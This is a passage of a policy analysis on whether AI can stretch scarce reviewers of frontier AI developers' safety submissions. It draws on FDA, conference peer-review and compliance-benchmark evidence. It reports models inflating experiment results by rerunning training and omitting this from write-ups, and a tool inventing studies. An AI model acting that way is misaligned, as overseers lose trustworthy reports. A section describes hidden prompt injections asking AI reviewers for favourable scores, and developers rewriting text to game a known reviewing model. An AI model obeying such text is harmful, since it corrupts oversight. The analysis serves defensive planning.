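The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, on 2 June 2025, four weeks ahead of its own deadline. The agency said Elsa significantly improved its operations, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*. A month earlier, an FDA official had said the technology cut the time for some review tasks from three days to minutes. That was one user's impression, and it doesn't show how long it took to check the AI's work.

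Other staff reported that Elsa invented studies or misrepresented real ones. Some reviewers called it clunky, and they also had to gather documents and enter them by hand. Invented studies can waste reviewers' time, because they may have to search several databases before concluding that a study doesn't exist.

By December 2025 more than 70% of FDA staff used Elsa voluntarily, according to the agency's internal data. This suggests they found it useful, though not necessarily for reviewing drugs. The agency then gave staff AI agents for more complex work, including reviews of products before they go on sale.

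In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 separate systems for applications and data. Staff can now query that data without uploading documents to each chat. The agency had also replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. The early complaints are therefore a poor guide to how the current tool performs, but the new model still needs to be tested.

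The FDA's plans have since become less certain. Marty Makary, the commissioner who launched Elsa, resigned in May, and his acting successor submitted a resignation effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). In November, the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Elsa has therefore not ended the staff shortage, though the shortage might have been worse without it. To find out whether Elsa helped, the FDA would have to compare the hours spent and mistakes made on similar applications reviewed with and without it.

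Patent offices use AI for a narrower task. In October 2025 the US Patent Office started a pilot in which an AI search sends applicants up to ten possibly relevant earlier documents before an examiner takes up the case. This could make up for some of the searching that hurried examiners skip. An examiner still has to decide whether those documents make the invention obvious, and hurried examiners cut back on that work most.

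### Omissions, changes and transcripts

AI can check a report for omissions. One of Anthropic's models did this with the August 2026 risk report, using the company's internal records. An outside reviewer usually lacks those records but could still use a model to compare public documents. For instance, a model could have matched the "0 of 16" in Anthropic's February report with the five different first answers in the system card.

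AI should also be useful for comparing versions of a report. METR noticed that the report on Opus 4.6 had dropped an assumption stated in its 2025 predecessor. Ordinary software can list every changed sentence, but a model might also identify which changes weaken the argument. The reviewer can then check each of those changes in a few minutes.

Using AI to review transcripts can save an enormous amount of time, but its accuracy can be very hard to establish. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search eleven months of contractors' messages, more than any human team could have read. Staff could easily check the transcripts that the model flagged, but they could not easily tell how many harmful ones it had missed.

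A random sample of unflagged transcripts can contain nothing harmful even when the model has missed many harmful ones. If a reviewer reads 300 and finds nothing harmful, the true rate is below about 1% (3 ÷ 300) with 95% confidence, which still allows for up to about 1.33 million harmful exchanges in 133 million. A better test would hide 100 known harmful transcripts among the others and count how many the model flags, although real misuse may look different from the planted examples.

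AI can also run tests and grade the answers. For example, UK AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, lets one model grade another's. But faster testing doesn't guarantee better checking. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study of social-science research in which teams of people with AI assistance were better than AI-led teams, but no better than teams without AI, at assessing whether results could be reproduced.

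### Can AI judge a research paper?

Scientific conferences have tested AI review on a much larger scale than regulators have, partly because they need help with a growing number of submissions. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026.

The most favourable result comes from a Harvard study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews that well-paid experts had written of 124 papers. Authors and journal editors had rated the human reviews unusually highly. Incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and the AI reviews cited no invented sources.

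An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did most of the judging. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, when given the full paper, the model preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Since models may favour text by other models, three former journal editors also judged ten of the pairs without knowing who had written which review. They preferred the AI reviews in most cases, but ten pairs is a small sample. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after an AI review.

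Other comparisons from 2026 had conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers of 119 papers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 papers above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models, instructions and human reviewers, so their results don't support a single conclusion about AI review.

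A model may also give different verdicts on the same paper from one run to the next. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study in which the steadiest model gave identical scores in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. This measure is strict, because one different score in ten counts as a failure. If all papers were equally hard to score, a model that gave its usual score 94.4% of the time would get about the same result (0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.56). Still, a reviewer who runs a model once can't tell whether the verdict is the usual one.

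### What the conference trials measured

Kim, Deng and colleagues tested the effect of letting reviewers use AI at ICML 2026 in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). They took papers whose authors would accept either policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them to a policy that banned AI. The other 15,191 stayed under a policy that let reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work.

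The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy) or average scores. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer. Reviewers who used AI said it saved time and improved their reviews, but this was their own impression, and the trial did not record their hours.

The trial measured the effect of the policies more than the effect of using AI, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. The result is therefore some evidence that allowing limited help won't change decisions much, but little evidence about the effect of letting AI do the judging.

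AAAI, another large AI conference, went further in late 2025 by giving every paper in full review an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI system produced 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each. The system examined each paper in five stages, wrote a review, criticised it and revised it. It did not score papers or replace any human reviewers.

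Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and overemphasised minor problems. About 49% of the reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI had missed something a person would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

Biswas and colleagues also used a model to plant errors in 783 copies of published papers. They compared their system with a single request for a review.

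| Where the planted error was | Found by a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the method | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation of the results | 52% | 75% |
| Definition of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance and relation to other work | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The system did worst where a reviewer has to look beyond the paper, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did when they brought up past accidents. The test didn't include human reviewers, who may not be much better. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found a planted flaw.

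The oldest of these trials used AI to improve human reviews at the 2025 ICLR conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly chose about half of 44,831 reviews for AI feedback on vague, mistaken or rude comments. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, though all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Acceptance rates did not change significantly.

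Each piece of feedback took about a minute to produce and cost about 50 cents, but the trial did not measure how much time the reviewers spent. They probably spent more, since they had to read the suggestions and revise their work. An institute might accept the extra time if better questions save a round of letters with the developer.

A further trial, planned for NeurIPS 2026, should show more about how reviewers use AI. The conference would assign reviewers at random to work alone, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and structured guidance. Senior reviewers would assess the results without knowing which group had produced them, and the organisers would record every exchange with the AI.

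Developers could also use AI to check their work before submitting it, which would leave reviewers with fewer simple mistakes to deal with. In January 2026, ICML offered authors feedback from a Google tool, and about 4,500 papers received it, each within about half an hour. In surveys from this trial and a similar one at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful, according to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026). Among participants with theory papers, 35.4% said it revealed gaps that took over an hour to fix.

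### Checking documents against the AI Act

Answering questions about the law is the easier part of compliance work, but specialist tools are not always good at it. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a challenge, which ran until about mid-August 2026, that tested five purpose-built assistants and three off-the-shelf systems on 110 questions about the AI Act. Only two of the five consistently beat the off-the-shelf systems. The questions covered the law as of 1 May, but amendments took effect on 27 July, so an assistant could score well and still give a reviewer outdated advice.

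Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested models on a task closer to a real compliance review. They had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, many with deliberate violations of the Act. Three legal experts, from a team of six, rated how likely each system was to comply, from 1 to 5. Ten models then did the same. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

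The excerpts each dealt with one article of the Act and described high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, rather than frontier models. The models also had only the text, so their assessments could show whether a document described a compliant system but not whether the description was true.

Researchers have started to apply the same idea to safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores automatic review of safety cases for conventional systems, written in a standard notation, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines model-written objections to such cases. Both subjects differ somewhat from frontier safety cases, where reviewers may disagree about what counts as good evidence.

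### What agreement with experts shows

A model can agree with experts most of the time and still be useless. Suppose 90 of 100 documents comply with the law. A model that approves all 100 agrees with the experts 90% of the time but finds none of the violations.

Marino and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. It is

*κ* = 1 − *D* ÷ *E*,

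where *D* is the disagreement observed and *E* is the disagreement expected if the model and the experts gave their usual mix of ratings at random. A perfect match scores 1, and the model that approves everything scores 0. In the version they used, a disagreement counts by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.863.

A one-point gap can still matter if it separates "probably complies" from "unclear". A smaller model, o3 mini, gave a higher rating than the experts' median on 54.2% of excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. A regulator that relied on it would let through too much, even though its ratings broadly followed the experts'.

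The experts did not agree closely with each other either, scoring 0.651 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. The benchmark therefore has no firm right answer for some documents. The scores don't show that the model was more reliable than the experts, because the model was compared with the median of three people, which smooths out individual quirks. A model that shares the experts' mistakes will also score well, so a high score shows only that it can imitate their judgement on this kind of document, whether or not that judgement is correct.

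### When does AI assistance pay?

Assistance gives a net gain when the time saved exceeds the time spent checking plus the cost of any extra mistakes. If all costs are in hours, the condition is

*H* − *A* − *V* > *M* × *C*,

where *H* is the time the task takes by hand, *A* is the time spent using the AI, *V* is the time spent verifying and correcting its work, *M* is the number of extra errors that get through and *C* is the average cost of each.

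Suppose a reviewer has 200 factual questions about a submission, such as how many attempts a model had at each test. Looking up each answer by hand takes 10 minutes, or about 33 hours in all. An AI answers at once and gives page numbers, so the reviewer can check each answer in 3 minutes. The AI can't answer 20 of the questions correctly. For those, it either reports that it can't answer, leaving the reviewer to look them up, or guesses wrongly.

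Models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Hours without checking | Hours with every answer checked | Checking pays if a wrong answer costs more than |
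|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 1.1 hours |
| 11% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 12.4 | 4.3 hours |
| 4% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 11.5 hours |

If the reviewer checks everything, AI saves more than 20 hours with any of the three models, and the choice of model hardly matters. The guessing rate matters if the reviewer skips the checks. With the 50% model, skipping them saves 11 hours but leaves ten wrong answers in the review. The example assumes that all three models fail on the same number of questions and that checking catches every error. A model may also guess less when it is given the document than when it recalls facts from memory, so the real rates could be lower.

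The trade-off is less favourable when reviewers use AI to judge an argument. Suppose a reviewer takes four hours to decide by hand whether the evidence supports a claim, and three and a half hours to verify an AI's verdict, saving half an hour. If relying on the AI led the reviewer to miss one more serious flaw in every 100 claims, and each missed flaw did harm equivalent to 100 lost hours, the expected loss would be one hour per claim, twice the saving.

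AI can still improve accuracy as an extra reviewer. Suppose a person finds half of the serious flaws in a submission, and an AI finds 64%, as the AAAI system did with planted errors. If they miss flaws independently, together they find 1 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 82%. They probably miss some of the same flaws, so the true figure would be lower. But this saves no time, because the person does the whole review and then has to read the AI's objections.

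Saving 20 hours on factual questions is worthwhile, but it is only about 3% of the 620 hours the DeepMind reviewers spent on one safety case. Even a perfect search tool would barely change the number of reviewers an institute needs. A tool that halved the time reviewers spend on judgement would help much more, provided they could trust its verdicts without repeating the work.

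## What new risks arise when AI reviews AI developers' submissions?

AI saves reviewers the most time when they accept its verdicts without repeating the work. But then its mistakes may go unnoticed, and developers have a reason to write for the model instead of for human reviewers. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and scientific publishing, since nobody seems to have measured these risks in reviews of AI developers' submissions.

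### Reviewers who trust the AI too much

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may accept a wrong verdict from the AI, or miss a flaw because the AI did not flag it.

Even experts can often make these mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They were given suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

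Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other half's. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them was about 28 points lower.

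Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't show how much worse people did than they would have alone. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below their baseline. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples, saw an AI's advice and could then change their minds. In 560 assessments, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer for a correct one 29 times. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

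People also correct AI less when correcting it takes more effort, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Reviewers may therefore be most likely to defer to AI on difficult judgements, where it could save them the most time.

Some evidence suggests that professionals are more careful than these results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, and the evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did their own kind of work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. *An LLM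 chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot used when patients move from primary care to specialists, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, although this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a wrong assessment.

Safety reviewers are experts doing their own work, so automation bias probably affects them less than it affected the radiologists. But they rarely find out whether a verdict was right, so they have few chances to learn how much they can trust a model.

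### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection means placing text in a document to change the behaviour of an AI model that reads it. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 research manuscripts with instructions, hidden from human readers, to give a favourable review. One author defended this as a way to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules, but Lin points out that a genuine trap would not ask for praise. The true number is probably higher, because authors could have removed the instructions before making their manuscripts public.

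Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, measured how well hidden requests for a positive review work. They had 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without such a request, and looked at the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10.

| Model | Papers whose score rose to 8 or more |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% |
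| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% |

GPT-5.4's figure is low partly because it rarely gave any paper an 8, but the instruction raised its score by any amount for only 9.5% of papers, compared with 76% for Gemini 3 Flash. A regulator would presumably use a strong model, so the risk from a simple instruction may be small. However, the main test used a single instruction, and a follow-up test on one model showed that the wording mattered a great deal, so someone who could try different wordings might do better.

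A large developer also has much more to lose than a researcher submitting one paper among thousands. If a reviewer found a hidden instruction in a risk report, the scandal would probably hurt the company more than a critical review would. An accident may be more likely than a deliberate attempt, because safety submissions often include transcripts of people trying to manipulate a model, and the reviewing model could follow an instruction in one of them.

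A false statement in plain sight can also mislead an AI reviewer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim that someone had already screened a piece of work could change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Telling the judge to ignore all such claims has a drawback, because true information from an earlier check can help it correct a mistake. Even a developer's true statement that METR was involved might make a model more lenient about sections that METR never examined.

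### Writing for a known reviewer

A developer can also improve its chances by rewriting a submission in a style that the reviewing model scores higher. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 60 conference papers, giving it each paper and an AI review of that paper. The science stayed the same, but AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average. The gain is modest, since the original papers averaged 7.3 from one AI reviewer and 6.1 from the other, but it came from a single automatic rewrite that broke no conference rule.

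A developer that knows which model will review its submission can try many versions. Suppose that an unsound claim has a 5% chance of getting past the model in any one version. The chance that at least one of *n* versions passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

or 92% for 50 versions. Some of these passes will be luck, because a model can give different verdicts on the same text, but the developer can run each successful version several more times and submit one that passes reliably. The final text need not contain anything false. It might simply describe a weak test in words that the model associates with strong ones.

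Companies also write with human reviewers in mind, as Boeing did when it presented its MCAS software as part of an older system. But Boeing could not test 50 descriptions on the FAA's engineers before submitting one. Rewriting can help, since a clearer submission is easier for everyone to check. The danger is that it improves the model's verdict without changing the evidence.

A reviewing body could keep its choice of model secret or pick one at random. This would help less if only a few models were good enough for the job, because a developer could test its drafts on all of them.

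### Models that make the same mistakes

A model may overlook an error because it would have made the same one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often models' answers match than they would by chance, given the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. Only agreement above that level suggests that they think alike.

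Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for the judged models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Meta Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test. They also found that models' mistakes had become more alike as the models became more capable. The study covered models from 2025 or earlier, so this trend may have changed.

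AI reviews of research papers show a similar pattern. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between scores from different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Criticisms by different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers.

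Adding a second model may therefore improve a review less than it seems. If each model misses a share *m* of the flaws, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

The AAAI conference's system missed 36% of planted errors. If *m* is 36%, two models whose misses are independent would together miss 13% of flaws. If *r* is 0.5, they would miss 24%. If they always miss the same flaws, they would miss 36%, the same as one model alone.

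Developers' submissions already contain results graded by AI. Anthropic disclosed that it relied largely on Claude Opus 4.5 to grade some tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Both models come from Anthropic and have similar training, so they could share blind spots. If a reviewer used another Claude model to assess the results, that model might miss the same problems. There is no evidence that Opus 4.5 graded these tests badly, and METR objected to their artificial scenarios but not to the grading.

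METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important checks, such as searching training environments for incentives to seek power, ideally with people verifying the models' judgements. It wanted to reduce the risk of models colluding or a single model missing something important. The same advice makes sense for outside reviewers.

Similarity between models is a stronger argument against replacing human reviewers than against using AI at all. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that about a quarter of the problems AI reviewers raised were ones no human reviewer had raised. Their best AI reviewer scored higher overall than the top-rated human on each paper, but it also made more incorrect criticisms. A person and a model can therefore each catch things the other misses, provided the person does not read the model's review first.

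### Submissions that cost almost nothing to write

Developers can use AI too, which may cancel the time that reviewers save. If AI cuts the time to check a claim by a share *s*, the reviewer's workload still grows when the number of claims rises by more than a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

A tool that cuts review time by 20% helps only if developers make less than 1.25 times as many claims as before. If AI saved only 20 of the 620 hours that the DeepMind reviewers spent, a submission with 4% more claims would cancel the saving. The same applies to public comments on proposed rules.

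AI-written reviews also give reviewers more to read. In Li and colleagues' test, human reviews averaged 155 words, while the averages for the 12 models ranged from 194 to 516. At ICLR 2026, 21% of the 75,800 reviews were AI-generated, according to labels Baumann and colleagues used.

Polished text can be misleading as well as long. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a better training method. Claude Fable 5 failed to improve performance, and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent method developed by humans. Both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. In their write-ups, the models also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and they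 barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on.

The researchers had to check every result. A developer that lets a model write up its safety tests could unknowingly pass on the same kind of exaggeration, and the reviewer would have to do checks that used to be the author's job.

There is no evidence yet that AI has made developers' submissions longer or less accurate. Each frontier developer releases only a few models a year, so the number of submissions is unlikely to overwhelm an office as papers from thousands of authors can overwhelm a conference. But each submission could still get longer and describe more tests.

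### Relying on a company under review

A regulator that wants the best model for its reviews may have to rent one from a company it supervises. The main concerns are confidentiality, price and the risk of losing access.

Submissions can contain trade secrets. If an office used an OpenAI model to review Anthropic's unredacted report, it would need assurance that OpenAI could not read the report. If it used Claude, Anthropic might be able to learn from the reviewer's questions which claims the reviewer doubted. A contract can forbid such access, and suppliers offer versions that don't train on a customer's data. But Chew and Yang (2026) warn in *Elsa's AI Model Migration* that suppliers may still keep records of use, and that settings for storing questions and answers can change when an agency switches models.

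Price is probably the smallest of these concerns. AAAI paid less than $1 for each AI review of a paper, while four person-months of a reviewer's time cost about $117,000. Even if a thorough AI review of a safety case cost $1,000 and the supplier then raised the price tenfold, it would cost less than a tenth as much as the human work.

Losing access is a more realistic danger, and it has happened to Claude users twice in 2026. In March, the US Department of Health and Human Services cut off its employees' access to Claude after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so the FDA, which is part of the department, moved Elsa from Claude to Gemini. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes an anonymous FDA employee who said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", including a year of training reviewers to write instructions for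 the model.

Chew and Yang explain that Elsa's search system and standard instructions were also designed around Claude, so the agency would have to adjust and retest them. They add that if two models analysed different parts of one application, inconsistencies between the analyses could help a company challenge the decision in court. Chew and Yang work for a law firm and its consulting arm, so they have some interest in emphasising such risks. The FDA released a new version of Elsa two months later, which suggests that the disruption was manageable. The FDA doesn't supervise Anthropic, and the government, not Anthropic, ended access, but a regulator in a dispute with its own supplier could face the same problem.

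The second time was in June, when Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in response to the US export controls (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Fable 5 became widely available again on 30 June, but Mythos 5 returned only for selected US organisations (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*). A European office that had built its reviews around Fable 5 would have lost access to it for more than two weeks, about as long as many testers get to examine a new model. An office that had used Mythos 5 would have needed a replacement.

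An office could avoid most of these problems by running an open model on its own computers. No supplier could then read its questions or switch the model off, although the model might be weaker than the best commercial ones.

### What the safeguards cost

The FDA says its experts verify everything that goes into and comes out of Elsa, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Thorough checking is a good protection against mistakes, but it could use up much of the time Elsa saves.

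Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* still relied too much on the AI after making their own estimates. Having the AI explain its answer is less dependable and can make people trust it more. Explanations help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, which is often not true of safety arguments.

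A hypothetical review shows how the time adds up. Suppose a submission makes 40 claims and a reviewer would need four hours to judge each by hand, or 160 hours in all. An AI judges every claim and raises 60 criticisms. The scientists in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about ten minutes each. The other times in the table are assumptions.

| Safeguard | Main risk it addresses | Reviewer's hours |
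|---|---|---|
| Judge ten random claims before seeing the AI's verdicts | Over-trust | 40 |
| Check all 60 criticisms | False criticisms | 10 |
| Run another company's model and judge the five claims on which the two disagree | Shared errors | 20 |
| Plant known flaws in a copy and count how many the AI finds | Blind spots | 10 |
| Compare the text the model receives with the visible pages | Hidden instructions | 1 |
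| Draw the reviewing model at random and keep its instructions secret | Writing for the model | 1 |
| Repeat part of the review on a backup model | Loss of access | 4 |

Together these take 86 hours, so AI still saves 74 of the original 160. Comparing the text with the visible pages is easy to adopt because software can do most of it. Judging claims before seeing the AI's verdicts takes the most time, so a hurried reviewer is most likely to cut it. If the AI is wrong about four of the 40 claims, a random sample of ten has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling only two would save another 32 hours but reduce that chance to 19%.

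## What else would make scarce reviewers go further?

Several remedies don't depend on AI. Some, such as charging developers fees or requiring them to hire auditors, add reviewers. Others save existing reviewers' time. Most have a track record in other industries, but nobody has used any of them on frontier models for long.

### Fees from developers

Fees from companies can pay for more reviewers, as they did at the US drug regulator, the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies that apply to sell new drugs, as long as the agency spent the money on reviewing applications. The FDA enlarged its drug-review staff by about three-quarters over about the next eight years, and its average review time fell by about 40% between 1991 and 2001. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that approval times fell as staff numbers rose, whether companies or taxpayers paid the salaries.

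The main objection is that a regulator may start to serve the companies that fund it. Congress has to renew the FDA's fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry. Drugs approved just before a deadline may have had more safety problems later. Until 2002 the FDA also couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, so the money paid for the quick decisions that companies wanted most. The evidence of harm to patients is weaker. Congressional auditors reported in 2002 that about 3.5% of drugs approved in the first eight years of fees had left the market for safety reasons, compared with about 3.1% in the eight years before.

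Most of these problems come from the bargaining rather than the fee. A legislature could set a fee by formula, make it compulsory and promise nothing about review speed. New York already makes large developers share the costs of its AI office, which doesn't issue approvals and so can't offer faster ones. But a few companies would pay nearly all the fees for frontier models, so each would have more influence over its regulator than a typical drug company has over the FDA.

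Developers could easily afford the fee. Fifty reviewers, enough in the earlier example to finish a review in about seven weeks on average, would cost $17.5 million a year at $350,000 each, or $3.5 million for each of five companies. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply its strictest duties only to developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. For a company at that threshold, the fee would be about 0.1% of its yearly AI spending.

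Fees don't help if the agency can't pay enough to hire the people it needs. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, addressed both funding and pay. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, the draft would have given the US centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, allowed it to charge fees, and let it pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale. The fee in the FRONTIER Act, which came out of that draft, would cover only the cost of registering large developers.

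### Private auditors

An auditor can take over part of a regulator's work, and the developer usually pays for the audit. The simplest kind of audit, a compliance review, may help even before the auditor finds anything. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell auditors about problems they haven't reported to senior management.

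Illinois will require such audits every year from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The Great American AI Act would have gone further. The US centre would have licensed private "independent verification organizations" to judge whether a developer's framework was good enough, as well as whether the developer followed it. The FRONTIER Act keeps this plan for the biggest companies, but puts a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of licensing.

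| Developer | Threshold over the previous three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

The verifier would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether it was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. This would give reviewers some of the influence that the US centre lacked in June. OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent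 audits of AI models* (2026). But the bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

Sceptics doubt that there are enough experts to staff these firms. Five very large developers would produce ten reports a year if each wrote two. If each report covered four risk areas, and each area took four person-months to check, as DeepMind's safety case did, checking them all would take 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 person-months a year, or about 13 full-time reviewers. That isn't many, but most qualified people already work for a developer, a government institute or an evaluator such as METR, and a verifier that hired from an institute or an evaluator would add no reviewers overall. The bill's drafters seem to have expected a shortage. Developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the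 government had licensed one able to take on work, and the GAO would report every year on whether verifiers could meet demand.

Auditors can still add capacity where the work doesn't require frontier expertise. An accountant can check whether a company ran the tests its framework requires, who signed off the results, and whether staff fixed a fault by the promised date. Judging whether those tests were hard enough takes a specialist. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, so an accounting firm could do the routine work and hire a few biologists for a week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* raises a more basic objection to a similar plan from OpenAI, that audits would rely on methods that don't exist yet. Auditors could start checking compliance without those methods, but their judgments about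 whether the tests were adequate would often be inconclusive.

Auditors can also leak confidential information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that involved outside firms. In one case, someone at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to steal Capital One's banking data. Developers can reduce this risk by logging what auditors read and keeping the most sensitive documents on their own premises, but these precautions slow the audit.

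### Who chooses the auditor, and who controls the report?

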